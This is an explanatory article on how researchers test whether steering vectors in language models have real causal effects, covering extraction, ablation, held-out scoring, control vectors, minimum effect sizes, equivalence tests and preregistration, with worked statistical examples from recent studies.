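# Causal validation of steering vectors and the effect sizes that count as evidence

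## What a steering vector is and how its effect is tested

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs to change what it writes. For example, a vector may make a chatbot agree with its users more often or refuse fewer requests. The method comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and usually needs less data than retraining (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*).

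Researchers also use steering vectors as evidence about how a model works. Adding a vector called "flattery" may make a model flatter its users even if the model doesn't rely on that vector whenever it flatters. The vector may represent something else that happened to accompany flattery in the examples used to make it. Adding any vector of the same size might have had the same effect, or the result may be a chance success among a hundred attempts. Ruling out these explanations takes an experiment with a fixed order of steps, and understanding the steps requires some idea of where in the model the vector is added.

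### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models that most steering studies use. The numbers the model computes at any stage are called its activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

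In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for one layer (leaving out a rescaling operation) essentially as

h(new) = h(old) + attention update + MLP update

Attention mainly moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. The running total h is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless a later layer removes it. The stream may have hundreds of dimensions in small models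 and tens of thousands in large ones.

Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can add a vector to it, and every later layer receives that vector as if an earlier layer had added it. No single coordinate of the stream has a special role, so researchers look for properties along directions, which are unit vectors pointing anywhere in the space. The dot product h·u measures how far an activation h extends along a direction u. The hypothesis that concepts correspond to such directions has known counterexamples, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

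### Extracting a direction

The simplest way to make a steering vector uses two prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) takes one prompt that expresses a property, such as love, and one that expresses its opposite, records the model's activations on each at one layer, and subtracts the second from the first. A single pair gives a noisy vector because the prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one.

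Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of contrast pairs, that is, pairs of inputs meant to differ only in the property of interest. Each of their pairs repeats one multiple-choice question and differs in the final answer letter. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang; the first copy ends with the letter for "yes", the second with the letter for "no". The researchers recorded activations at that letter and computed

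v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

where h⁺ stands for activations on the examples that show the behaviour and h⁻ for those on the examples that do not. Whatever the two members of a pair share cancels in the subtraction. Whatever differs consistently ends up in v, wanted or not. If the examples of the behaviour are also longer or more formal, v will point partly towards length or formality. More data does not cure this. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples vary widely from sample to sample, while vectors built from 200 to 500 come out almost identical (cosine similarity above 0.99). That is stability, and a confound in the examples would be just as stable.

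A direction can also come from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from the activations. A linear probe computes w·h + b and turns the result into a probability; its weight vector w, scaled to length one, is the direction. This direction can differ from the mean difference, which joins the centres of the two groups of activations, because training the probe finds the combination of coordinates that best separates the groups. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two other variants, one that works on individual attention heads and one that takes the first principal component of the pair differences, the axis along which they vary most.

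### Adding the vector, removing the direction

Two interventions turn a direction into an experiment. In the notation of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly adapted, they are

addition: h ← h + αv

ablation: h ← h − (h·u)u, for a unit vector u

Suppose the stream had only two dimensions, with h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0). Adding v = (2, 0) with α = 1.5 gives (6, 4). Ablating u removes only the component along u, which gives (0, 4). Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation shifts each one by the size of its component along u, so it leaves an activation with no such component unchanged.

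The multiplier α is the dose. The same α can be a large change in one model or layer and a small one in another, because activations differ in size. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore also gives the dose as a fraction of the median length of the layer's activations. Its first doses of 5, 10, 20 and 40, applied to a unit vector, were at most 8.6% of that length.

If adding v changes a behaviour, then v is sufficient to change it at that layer and dose and on those inputs. This does not show that the model's activations normally move along v when it produces the behaviour. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a component is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. They test this by transplanting activations from a run that contains the relevant information into one that lacks it.

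If a behaviour weakens once u is ablated, it depended at least in part on the component of the activations along u. Studies often remove the direction thoroughly. For example, *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), which studies empathy in model responses, projects it out of the output of every layer at every token position. If the behaviour doesn't change after ablation, other directions may be carrying the same information. If it disappears, the model may have broken. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that ablation can leave activations in a meaningless place, and reports a model that collapsed into nonsense. The lower refusal rate of such a model is not evidence that refusal depended on u.

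### Three claims that need different evidence

The weakest claim is that a property is decodable, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing. A high AUROC shows that the information is present, but Belinkov (2021) stressed in *Probing Classifiers* that this does not show that the property plays any part in the model's predictions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses for causal experiments to confirm. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), for example, one direction carried statistically significant information about whether a model would give in to pushback, but ablating it had no effect.

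Adding or ablating a direction can establish that it changes behaviour, but not whether it does so through the concept it is named after. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from questions about social norms. If the option "expected" is labelled C in all the examples used to build a vector, a later gain for C may come from a push towards the concept or towards the letter. The test scores look the same in both cases.

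A behavioural change alone is not enough to support the strongest claim, that the model uses the direction for the property it is named after. The change also has to follow the property when the experimenter separates it from the letter, the wording or the topic, and related behaviours should change less (specificity). The evidence is much stronger if ablation agrees with addition. Even then, the direction need not be the only structure in the model that represents the property, as Barez and colleagues note for refusal.

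### What the experimenter measures

Three kinds of outcome recur in this literature, and a change in one is no guarantee of a change in another.

The most sensitive measure is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Braun and colleagues take the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour (the matching answer) minus the logit of the answer that does not, and define the steering effect as the steered difference minus the unsteered one. A shift of one logit multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 2.7. That raises the probability of the matching answer from 50% to 73% if the model was undecided, but only from about 2% to 5% if the matching answer started four logits behind, in which case nearly every answer the model gives stays the same. Some studies instead report the probability of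 the matching answer, which changes little near 0 and 1 even when the logits shift substantially.

A behaviour rate is the share of responses in which the behaviour occurs, such as the percentage of harmful requests refused. It is the easiest measure to interpret, but it needs many more prompts because each response contributes only a yes or a no.

For free text, a second language model usually judges each response. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate responses from 1 to 10 for how much of the steered behaviour they displayed. Judge scores capture differences of degree, but the points on such a scale have no fixed meaning, and the judge makes errors. Gao and colleagues took more care with their scores than most studies do. They used three judges on 918 responses and took the median. Two people who did not know the conditions checked 180 of the responses, and a third settled disagreements.

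### Build, choose, freeze, score

In every steering experiment, researchers choose which examples to build the vector from, which layer to apply it to, what dose to use, and how to score the outcome. They should make all these choices using development data. They first build the vector on one part of this data, then try out layers and doses on another part, often called the validation set.

The search can be large. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested 22 layers at 5 doses each for every behaviour, which took 110 steered runs. They used 300 examples to build each vector, 50 to choose the setting, and another 50 only for the final report. A good search also excludes settings that damage the model. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, first discards any setting that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a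 set amount, then picks the one with the best validation score.

Then the researchers fix all their choices and score the vector once on held-out data, which are examples they didn't use to make any of those choices. Scoring the vector only once matters as much as using held-out data. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates this with two classifiers. As soon as someone prefers one to the other because of its test score, they have used that score for selection, and the winner's result needs to be corrected for it.

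Stricter studies make the freeze verifiable through preregistration, a dated record of predictions and pass marks. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, committed a document to version control before computing any held-out results for a model. The document fixed the data split, the layers, the method for computing the direction, and six predictions, each with a numerical pass mark. A pass mark can include a minimum effect size, the smallest change the study will count as meaningful.

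The original contrastive work used a less strict test. Panickssery and colleagues held out 50 questions per behaviour when building the vectors, but they used those same questions both to choose the best layer and to measure the effect they reported there. In the smaller of their two models, the strongest effects clustered around layer 13 across behaviours, which is unlikely to be chance, so there is little doubt that an effect exists. Its reported size is less certain because choosing the layer this way could have inflated it.

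### The best of 120 useless settings

How far selection can inflate a result is easy to work out. Take a direction that does nothing. A researcher tries it at 30 layers and 4 doses, 120 settings, and for each one compares 100 steered prompts with 100 unsteered ones. The behaviour occurs in 20% of responses whatever the researcher does. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is

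√(0.2 × 0.8/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) ≈ 0.057

or 5.7 percentage points. The largest of 120 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.57 standard errors above the mean, so the best setting will typically show a gain of a little over 14 points. The behaviour seems to have risen from 20% to 34%.

This result would pass an ordinary significance test that treated the winning setting as the only one tried, because such a test requires a gain of about 11 points. On average, three of the 120 useless settings gain that much by chance. But the winning setting's expected effect on fresh prompts is zero.

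In practice, results from different settings are correlated, which shrinks the illusory gain. If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, the expected maximum is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Using one unsteered run as the baseline for all 120 settings produces a correlation of 0.5, because chance error in the baseline shifts every comparison by the same amount. The best setting then shows an illusory gain of about 10 points. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations and give similar results. At a correlation of 0.9, the illusory gain drops below 5 points.

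Correlation of this kind probably explains why measured selection effects can be mild. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) chose the best layer for a probe on validation data and then scored it on a test split. Nine of 12 models did worse on the test split, as expected from selection, but the average gap in either direction was only 4.3%, and the top few layers had very similar scores to begin with. Steering results, which also depend on a dose, may be less smooth than these probe scores.

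Trying fewer settings also helps. Hundia and colleagues ranked layers by how well the vector separated the examples used to build it, which requires no steering, and then tried steering only at the top layer or the top three. This cut the number of runs from 110 to 5 or 15. With the numbers from the example above, the best of 5 independent useless settings would show a gain of between 6 and 7 points instead of 14. In the team's multiple-choice tests, trying only the top three layers recovered a median of 97% of the full sweep's improvement.

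### How far the held-out data lie from the development data

Held-out data can differ a little or a lot from the data that shaped the vector. The easiest test uses new questions of the same kind in the same format, and a vector can pass it even if its effect depends on that format. A harder test uses new topics. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) scores its vectors on 50 new prompts, some like the originals, some on other topics and some in another genre. The hardest test holds out a whole condition, such as the prompt template. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) extracts vectors with one template and tests them with another, over 56 ordered pairs of templates for each task. Gao and colleagues keep the vector fixed and reassign the answer letters.

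Related examples must also be kept together, in either the development set or the test set. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) worked with networks trained on simulated fluid flow, where consecutive frames look almost alike. Splitting by frame would have put near-copies of the test data into the development set, so Modgil split by whole simulation. Similarly, with language models, all rewordings of a scenario should go in the same set.

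Correlations between responses to related prompts also reduce the amount of independent data in a study. Suppose 100 prompts consist of 10 situations with 10 rewordings each, and two responses to the same situation have a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 18 independent observations. The standard error of a 20% rate then grows from 4 percentage points to more than 9.

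*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) examines whether the activation difference between "next" and "previous", taken from prompts about the integers 0 to 15, has the same effect on prompts about the letters a to p. One replication produced 2,432 rows of results per data split, but Shan ran the significance test on 16 units, one for each position in the sequence.

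Sometimes the unit is the training run, because a network retrained from another random seed may organise its activations differently, and testing more prompts on the same network doesn't reveal this. Modgil states that the confidence intervals in two of the three fluid studies leave out variation between seeds, and reports the results for each seed in the third study. In that study, a direction controlling the shape of the flow appeared in 3 of 5 new seeds, one short of the preregistered threshold of 4.

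Shan's second, independent check eliminated most of the initial discoveries. Of 36 candidate transfers, 5 passed on the construction data and 3 on the confirmation data, but only 1 passed on both. Of the four that passed only on the construction data, two failed the statistical test on the confirmation data. The other two did not reach that test because the model no longer performed the underlying task reliably enough on the new prompts.

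### Controls

An effect measured on held-out data should also be compared with the effect of a control vector, which is random or unrelated but has the same length. Adding any large vector disturbs a model, and the disturbance alone may make it refuse less or agree more, whatever the vector represents. The control measures how much a disturbance of that size does by itself. Control vectors can also change behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction moved the measured behaviour by about 7 to 8 points at the two strongest doses. The vector being tested therefore has to produce a larger effect than the control, as well as a change from the unsteered model.

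Random vectors are a weak control, and Shan's one successful candidate shows why a study should include a stronger one. The real difference vector closed 55% of the gap between the old answer and the new one. Random vectors of equal length closed about 3%, and a vector taken from the same model but for the wrong operation closed 29%. Nearly all of the effect looks specific to the operation when compared with the random control, but only about half does when compared with the wrong-operation vector. Shan also ran four interventions that should change nothing, such as replacing an activation with itself, and confirmed that they did nothing, which rules out the software as the cause of the effect.

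If steering has no measured effect, the direction may not influence the behavior, or the test may be unable to detect a change. A positive control, which is a manipulation already known to work, can distinguish these explanations. An explicit instruction can serve as the control, and Panickssery and colleagues report the numbers needed, though they collected them to compare steering with prompting. In the larger of their two models, a system prompt asking for short-sighted choices raised the average probability of the short-sighted answer from 0.49 to 0.81, so that test can detect a change. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the corresponding prompt moved the score only from 0.63 to 0.67, and adding the sycophancy vector moved it to 0.60. A measure that hardly responds to a direct instruction cannot show that the vector has no effect. Even with a measure that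 does respond, a non-significant result does not show that any effect is too small to matter. Showing that requires an equivalence test against a margin stated in advance.

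## Fixing in advance the smallest effect that counts

An effect can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. A significance test checks only whether the 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, excludes zero. This is much easier to achieve with many prompts than with few, and a researcher can have one language model write thousands of prompts and run another model on them overnight.

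In the earlier example, a behaviour occurs in 20% of unsteered responses. With 100 prompts in each arm (steered and unsteered), the rate has to rise by about 12 points before the interval excludes zero. With 10,000 prompts per arm, a rise of 1.1 points is enough, and with a million, 0.11 points. Any vector that has an effect will pass with enough prompts, and nearly every vector has some effect, because all later layers receive whatever an experimenter adds to the residual stream. The textbook chapter *Equivalence testing* illustrates the problem with ibuprofen. If the drug lowered depressive symptoms by 0.00000001 standard deviations, the hypothesis of no effect would be false, but the drug would be useless against depression.

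### Judging an interval against a minimum

A minimum effect size gives the interval a second line to clear. Suppose researchers state before scoring that steering must raise the rate by at least 10 points. Five possible results then lead to these verdicts:

| 95% interval for the change (points) | Excludes zero? | Verdict with a minimum of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 20 | Yes | Passes |
| 2 to 6 | Yes | Real but too small |
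| 4 to 16 | Yes | Real, but may be too small |
| −3 to 14 | No | Undetermined |
| −3 to 4 | No | Too small, and possibly zero |

The interval from −3 to 14 allows for an effect well above the minimum, which the interval from −3 to 4 rules out. A researcher who checked only whether each interval included zero would treat these last two results as the same failure and accept the first three.

A looser rule requires a significant result and a best estimate at or above the minimum. The interval from 4 to 16 passes under this rule because its midpoint is 10. However, luck has more influence on which vectors pass. With 290 prompts per arm, a vector whose true effect is 7 points will produce an estimate of 10 or more about one time in five. A vector whose true effect is exactly 10 will do so about half the time, however many prompts the researchers use.

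### Equivalence tests

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) write in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that reporting non-significant comparisons as "no effect" is one of the most widespread misreadings in science.

The standard way to show that an effect is too small to matter is to run two one-sided tests, a method that *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains for psychologists. Researchers set a lower and an upper bound from the smallest effect they care about, say −5 and +5 points. One test checks whether the data rule out an effect of +5 or more, and the other checks whether they rule out an effect of −5 or less. If both succeed, the researchers can conclude that any effect lies between the bounds. When each test has a 5% error rate, this is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval falls inside the bounds, since that interval leaves 5% on each side.

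For example, suppose the behaviour occurs in 20% of unsteered and 21% of steered responses. With 1,000 prompts per arm, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 4 percentage points, which is inside the bounds, so the effect is too small to matter. With 200 per arm, it runs from about −6 to 8, so the result is inconclusive. Both results would be non-significant in an ordinary test.

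### How many prompts each claim needs

The sample a study needs depends on the distance between the effect the researchers expect and the value they want to rule out. For two independent arms with rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is

n per arm = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / distance²

where a reflects the error rate (1.96 for 5% two-sided, 1.645 for 5% one-sided) and b the power, the chance of a positive result if the expected effect is real (0.84 for 80%). To detect a rise from 20% to 30%, the value to rule out is zero, so the distance is 0.10:

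(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.10² ≈ 290

Detecting a rise of 5 points takes about 1,090 prompts per arm, because halving the distance nearly quadruples the sample.

Showing that an effect exceeds a minimum is harder than showing that it exceeds zero, because the test has to detect a smaller difference. If the true effect is 10 points and the minimum is 5, a one-sided test needs about 915 prompts per arm, three times as many as it takes to show that the same effect exceeds zero. If the true effect equals the minimum, no sample is large enough. Researchers who want a vector to clear a minimum of 10 points should therefore expect an effect well above 10, or set a lower minimum. An equivalence test with bounds of ±5 points needs about 1,100 prompts per arm when the true effect is zero.

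Researchers usually run the same prompts with and without the vector, which reduces the number of prompts needed when most responses stay the same. If steering switched the behaviour on for 14% of prompts and off for 4%, about 130 prompts, each run twice, would be enough to detect the 10-point rise. Using several rewordings of each situation increases the number needed. With ten rewordings per situation and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the requirement rises from 290 prompts per arm to about 1,600.

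### Emotion representations: significant changes graded as null

Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, applied preregistered minimum effect sizes, called floors, to a large set of comparisons. It is a useful example because some of the changes were almost certainly real but still fell below their floors. The study did not steer the models or measure their behaviour, so it provides no evidence that they use these representations when they write.

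Hollowell compared six of Google's Gemma 2 models, a base version and a version trained further to follow instructions at each of three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters). To get a vector for each of 171 emotions in each model, Hollowell averaged the activations over stories depicting that emotion and subtracted the average over all 205,200 stories. Hollowell then removed components common in emotionally neutral text and looked for the axes along which the 171 vectors vary most. The first axis tracks how pleasant an emotion is, and the second tracks how arousing it is, though less closely.

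Instruction training lowered the second axis's share of the variation by 0.32 percentage points, averaged over the three sizes, with a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. It raised the third axis's share by 0.15 points (p = 0.0013). Both changes survived correction for multiple tests, but Hollowell graded them as null because they were smaller than the 1-point floor. For the second axis, the p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.42 to −0.22 points. This interval excludes a change as large as the floor, so the second axis's verdict would be the same under the stricter interval rule.

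The evidence for the other nulls is weaker. The correlation between the second axis and human ratings of arousal fell by 0.083, less than the floor of 0.15 (p = 0.36). An interval calculated from that p-value extends to roughly −0.25, well past the floor, so the result would count as undetermined under the table above. Hollowell acknowledges that a null grade means the measured difference was below the floor and does not show that there is no difference.

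From the smallest model to the largest, the arousal correlation rose by 0.168 in the base versions and 0.215 in the instruction-trained ones. Both rises exceeded the floor, but neither was significant (p = 0.24 and 0.20), and Hollowell reported them as leads. In an unregistered reanalysis that accounted for every correlation using the same 45 rated emotions, both rises were highly significant. But when Hollowell measured the smallest models one layer later, as a preregistered robustness check, the rises shrank to 0.012 and 0.119. Requiring both a minimum effect size and a small p-value would not have revealed this dependence on a single layer.

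The grades also don't show whether a change in a model's representation of emotions is large enough to be important, because the floors are based on estimates of how much the measurements might vary. The 1-point floor came from a 1-point mismatch between a caption and a figure in an earlier study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues. The floor of 0.15 is one standard error for the difference between two correlations over 45 emotions, rounded up, and it is too strict because the calculation treats the two sets of emotions as independent.

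### Compressed models: a margin narrower than the intervals

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, used an equivalence test on steered models. They asked whether quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, makes steering more damaging to the model's other abilities. Their main comparison used vectors for positive or negative sentiment in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, at full, 8-bit and 4-bit precision.

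For each version, they found the dose at which steering reached a set fraction, usually half, of its largest effect on sentiment. They then measured how much accuracy the model lost at that dose on about 200 school mathematics problems. The outcome was the loss in the compressed version minus the loss at full precision. They preregistered a margin of 0.03, or 3 points of accuracy, and three verdicts: "equivalent" if the whole 90% interval lay within ±0.03, "meaningfully worse" if it lay entirely above +0.03, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

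Before collecting data, Bhandari and Wade did a power calculation and found that any single comparison had a near-zero chance of an "equivalent" verdict. If a model solves 85% of 200 problems, the standard error of its accuracy is 2.5 points. Each outcome combines four such accuracies, so its standard error is about 5 points if the errors are independent. Its 90% interval is then about 16 points wide, too wide to fit inside the 6-point band. Bhandari and Wade repeated each comparison five times with fresh samples, which narrowed the intervals, and planned to pool 12 comparisons covering four models and three behaviours.

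Bhandari and Wade have so far published only the three sentiment comparisons for each level of compression. All six single-model verdicts were "inconclusive". In four of the six, the interval was wider than the band, so even an estimate of zero could not have produced an "equivalent" verdict. The 8-bit results pooled over three models gave −0.010, with an interval from −0.026 to 0.007. This meets the rule for "equivalent", but Bhandari and Wade treat it as descriptive because the planned pool is incomplete. The pooled 4-bit result was inconclusive, with an interval from −0.067 to 0.033.

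One single-model interval excluded zero. In the 4-bit version of Mistral, steering lowered accuracy by 8 points less than at full precision, with an interval from −0.135 to −0.024. The result was inconclusive under the preregistered rule because the interval crosses −0.03, but a researcher using significance alone might have concluded that compression protects models from the side effects of steering. Compression had also lowered this model's accuracy by 18 or 19 points before any steering, so steering had less accuracy to reduce.

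### Checking that a study can pass its own test

In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) found that the dose needed for half the maximum effect on refusals often differs between ordinary chat and an agent, a model that works through a task in several steps with tools. Pinto then preregistered an experiment to test whether that dose would change if the agent's formatting instructions were edited and the information about the task stayed the same. Pinto estimated the cost at about $205 but did not run the experiment.

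A free preliminary check had to show that the planned measurement could rank the edits. The check failed in all six combinations of model family and measurement length, so Pinto did not launch the experiment, even though money and statistical power were available. An analysis Pinto wrote after seeing these results confirmed that the causal part of the preregistered claim, which needed at least two model families, could not be established under the registered rules. Counting only the first measurement length would have let two families pass, but Pinto rejected that option because it meant choosing the criterion after seeing which one passed.

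Some tests include too few cases for any result to be significant. Pinto also registered a test of whether two geometric properties of steering vectors predict the shift in dose across four models. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even a perfect match gives a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, which is above the 5% threshold. Pinto reports this limit and has not yet run the test.

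Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, made such checks a general requirement after two unsuccessful audits. Zhang trained coding models with rewards from test suites of different strictness, and required a hand audit to confirm the labels on wrong programs before the main analysis. The first audit was void, and the second failed when evidence overturned 6 of 20 labels. Zhang says the second failure was predictable from numbers already in the plan. Zhang then required every new pass mark to come with a calculation showing at least an 80% chance of passing if the instrument is sound.

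The 4-of-5 threshold in Modgil's fluid study looks reasonable but misses this standard. If the direction really appears in 80% of retrained networks, it has only a 74% chance of passing.

### Which rule should decide

Researchers disagree about which intervals justify accepting a direction as causal. The most permissive rule requires only that the interval exclude zero. One necessity-check protocol applies this rule to safety probes, which monitor a model's activations for unwanted behaviour. The user ablates the probe's direction at every token and computes a 95% interval for the change in the behaviour rate. If the interval excludes zero on the expected side, the direction counts as a causal handle on the behaviour. If not, the protocol raises an alarm that no linear direction at that layer controls the behaviour.

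This rule has some merit because even a small effect can show that a model uses a direction, and small effects can matter in practice. If a model answers a million requests a day, a change of 0.1 percentage points affects a thousand responses, which is a lot if the behaviour is dangerous. But under this rule, both outcomes depend too much on sample size. A direction that accounts for a trivial share of the behaviour counts as a causal handle if the test uses enough prompts. When there are too few, applying the rule means taking a non-significant result as evidence of absence, an error that Tomek and colleagues warn about. For example, an ablation effect with an interval from −15 to 2 points is not significant, but the interval includes large drops, so the direction may still be relevant.

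A fixed minimum avoids the first problem, and combining it with an equivalence test also avoids the second. Its weakness is that two results on either side of the minimum are treated differently even if the difference between them is noise. For example, a study of giving in to pushback, described later, uses a minimum AUROC of 0.70, so a probe at 0.71 would pass and one at 0.69 would fail.

Zhang therefore adopted the rule that no conclusion may rest on one number crossing one threshold. In the main result, models trained with the stricter tests scored 0.20 points higher on held-out problems than models trained with the leaky ones. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, below the preregistered margin of 1.5. Five other ways of calculating the bound also put it below the margin, at 1.07 or less. Zhang adds that the design could not reliably detect gaps between roughly 0.2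 and 1.5 points, so the leaky tests may still have done some harm.

This rule still leaves room for a minimum, since Zhang fixed a margin and used it. Without a margin, authors could describe almost any interval as encouraging. For a steering vector, the most defensible approach is to preregister a minimum effect, count the result as evidence only if the whole interval clears that minimum, and report whether other reasonable analyses agree.

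### Where the minimum comes from

The choice of a smallest effect that counts is sometimes arbitrary. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey study of 43 countries, reports that the researchers found no clear substantive basis for a minimum and settled on a tenth of a standard deviation. Steering studies often have the same problem, since few earlier results show how much a behaviour must change to matter. But requiring only that the interval exclude zero also sets a minimum, at zero, which nobody considers an important effect. Stating a minimum at least lets readers substitute their own and reinterpret the interval.

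Researchers can also base the smallest effect that counts on something outside the data. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100-millimetre scale for lower back pain, where the smallest important difference is 9 millimetres because patients at that point say they feel slightly better instead of the same. The nearest equivalent in steering is one step on the scoring scale. If a judge rates responses from 1 to 10, an average change of one point means a typical response moved to the next grade, and a change of 0.05 means perhaps one response in twenty did. The step should be larger than the judge's own errors, and human readers should be able to see the difference. A later section describes an experiment on ethical frameworks with a margin of 1/12.

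Researchers can also set the minimum as a fraction of the effect of a plain instruction. In Panickssery and colleagues' larger model, a system prompt raised the probability of short-sighted answers by 32 points, so requiring a vector to achieve half as much would set the minimum at 16 points. This rule keeps the minimum in proportion to what the behaviour and the test allow, but it sets the minimum too low when the prompt has little effect. The sycophancy prompt in the same study changed the sycophancy score by only 4 points, which would make the minimum 2 points.

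The practical drawbacks of steering are the best basis for the threshold when people intend to use the vector. If steering lowers a model's accuracy by 3 points, its users can decide how large an improvement in behaviour would justify that loss. The same reasoning applies to a margin for harm. In Bhandari and Wade's full-precision models, steering lowered accuracy by between 2 and 5 points, so with a margin of 3 points, a loss of 2 points could more than double and still count as equivalent. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that writes cheerful replies but not for one that does calculations.

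A replication can derive the smallest effect that counts from the original study. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication in brain stimulation research, used the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. For an original steering study with 100 prompts per arm and a base rate of 20%, that effect is about 9 percentage points. A replication that ruled out a larger effect would show that the original study was too small to provide convincing evidence, though it would not prove the vector useless.

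However the minimum effect is chosen, it needs to specify the steering dose at which it applies. Pinto could compare steering in an agent with steering in chat for five combinations of model and behaviour. In all five, the effect was larger in the agent at one dose and smaller at another. Depending on the dose, the same vector could therefore meet or fail a requirement that its effect in an agent be at least 80% of its effect in chat.

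### What preregistration cannot fix

A dated plan prevents researchers from moving the pass mark after they see the result, but it doesn't ensure that the measure is a good one. Bhandari and Wade first registered MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, as their measure of lost ability. They steered only the last token position, and the test takes a single reading per question, so accuracy stayed flat at every dose. When they steered all positions as a positive control, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. If they had kept the original plan, they would have reported that steering caused no loss of ability. They replaced the test and recorded the change with its date.

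Another of their registered rules failed for response length. The rule set the comparison dose using the most extreme length that steering produced, but at high doses the models stopped producing text. The most extreme length was therefore zero in three of four models, and every comparison dose at the 50% level fell in the range where the output was collapsing. They withdrew the confirmatory claim about length and reported a corrected version as exploratory.

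A plan can also leave gaps. Hollowell fixed the floors and predictions before seeing data, but chose some details of the tests when each model's measured values were already available. Pinto checked 299 registered decision rules against the analysis code and found that for two of them, both in a completed study, the code could not output either registered outcome. Pinto wrote the missing analyses after seeing the data and says they do not count as blind tests.

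Preregistering a minimum effect also does not make it demanding. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, a random direction had an effect of 7 to 8 points, so it would have passed a preregistered minimum of 5 points measured only against the unsteered model.

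## Contrastive vectors on multiple-choice questions: averages, failures and answer letters

Contrastive activation addition, which averages activation differences over many contrast pairs, became known through its average effects on a few behaviours. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 40 datasets and examined its effect on each question separately.

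### Forty datasets, one question at a time

Most of the datasets come from a collection that a language model wrote to probe AI assistants' opinions, personality and attitudes to risk. Each question offers two options, one of which shows the behaviour. Tan and colleagues built vectors on 40% of each dataset, used 10% to choose a layer, and kept 50% for testing. They steered two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

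For each question, they computed the logit difference, which is the logit of the answer showing the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, at seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to these differences and called its slope the steerability. A slope of 1 means that raising the dose by 1 adds one logit to the difference. A negative slope means that raising the dose reduces the difference, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

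Every dataset contained questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets they made up almost half. In datasets with a low typical slope, the questions often fell into two clusters, sometimes on opposite sides of zero. The choice of layer does not explain these failures. When Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on the worst datasets, the best layer was almost always the one they had already used.

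The answer letters explained some of the spread. Tan and colleagues had shuffled the options so that the behaviour's answer was A as often as B, which should stop the vector from pointing towards a letter. But the vectors worked better when the behaviour's answer had a particular letter, which was B in a dataset about accepting neutral changes to one's goals and A in one about self-awareness. In datasets with yes/no answers, vectors tended to work better when "Yes" expressed the behaviour.

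Language models also prefer some answer letters without steering, but that preference affects the starting score. Tan and colleagues found a bias in how far steering moves the score, so correcting for the model's ordinary preference would not remove it. The letter and the yes/no wording accounted for much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

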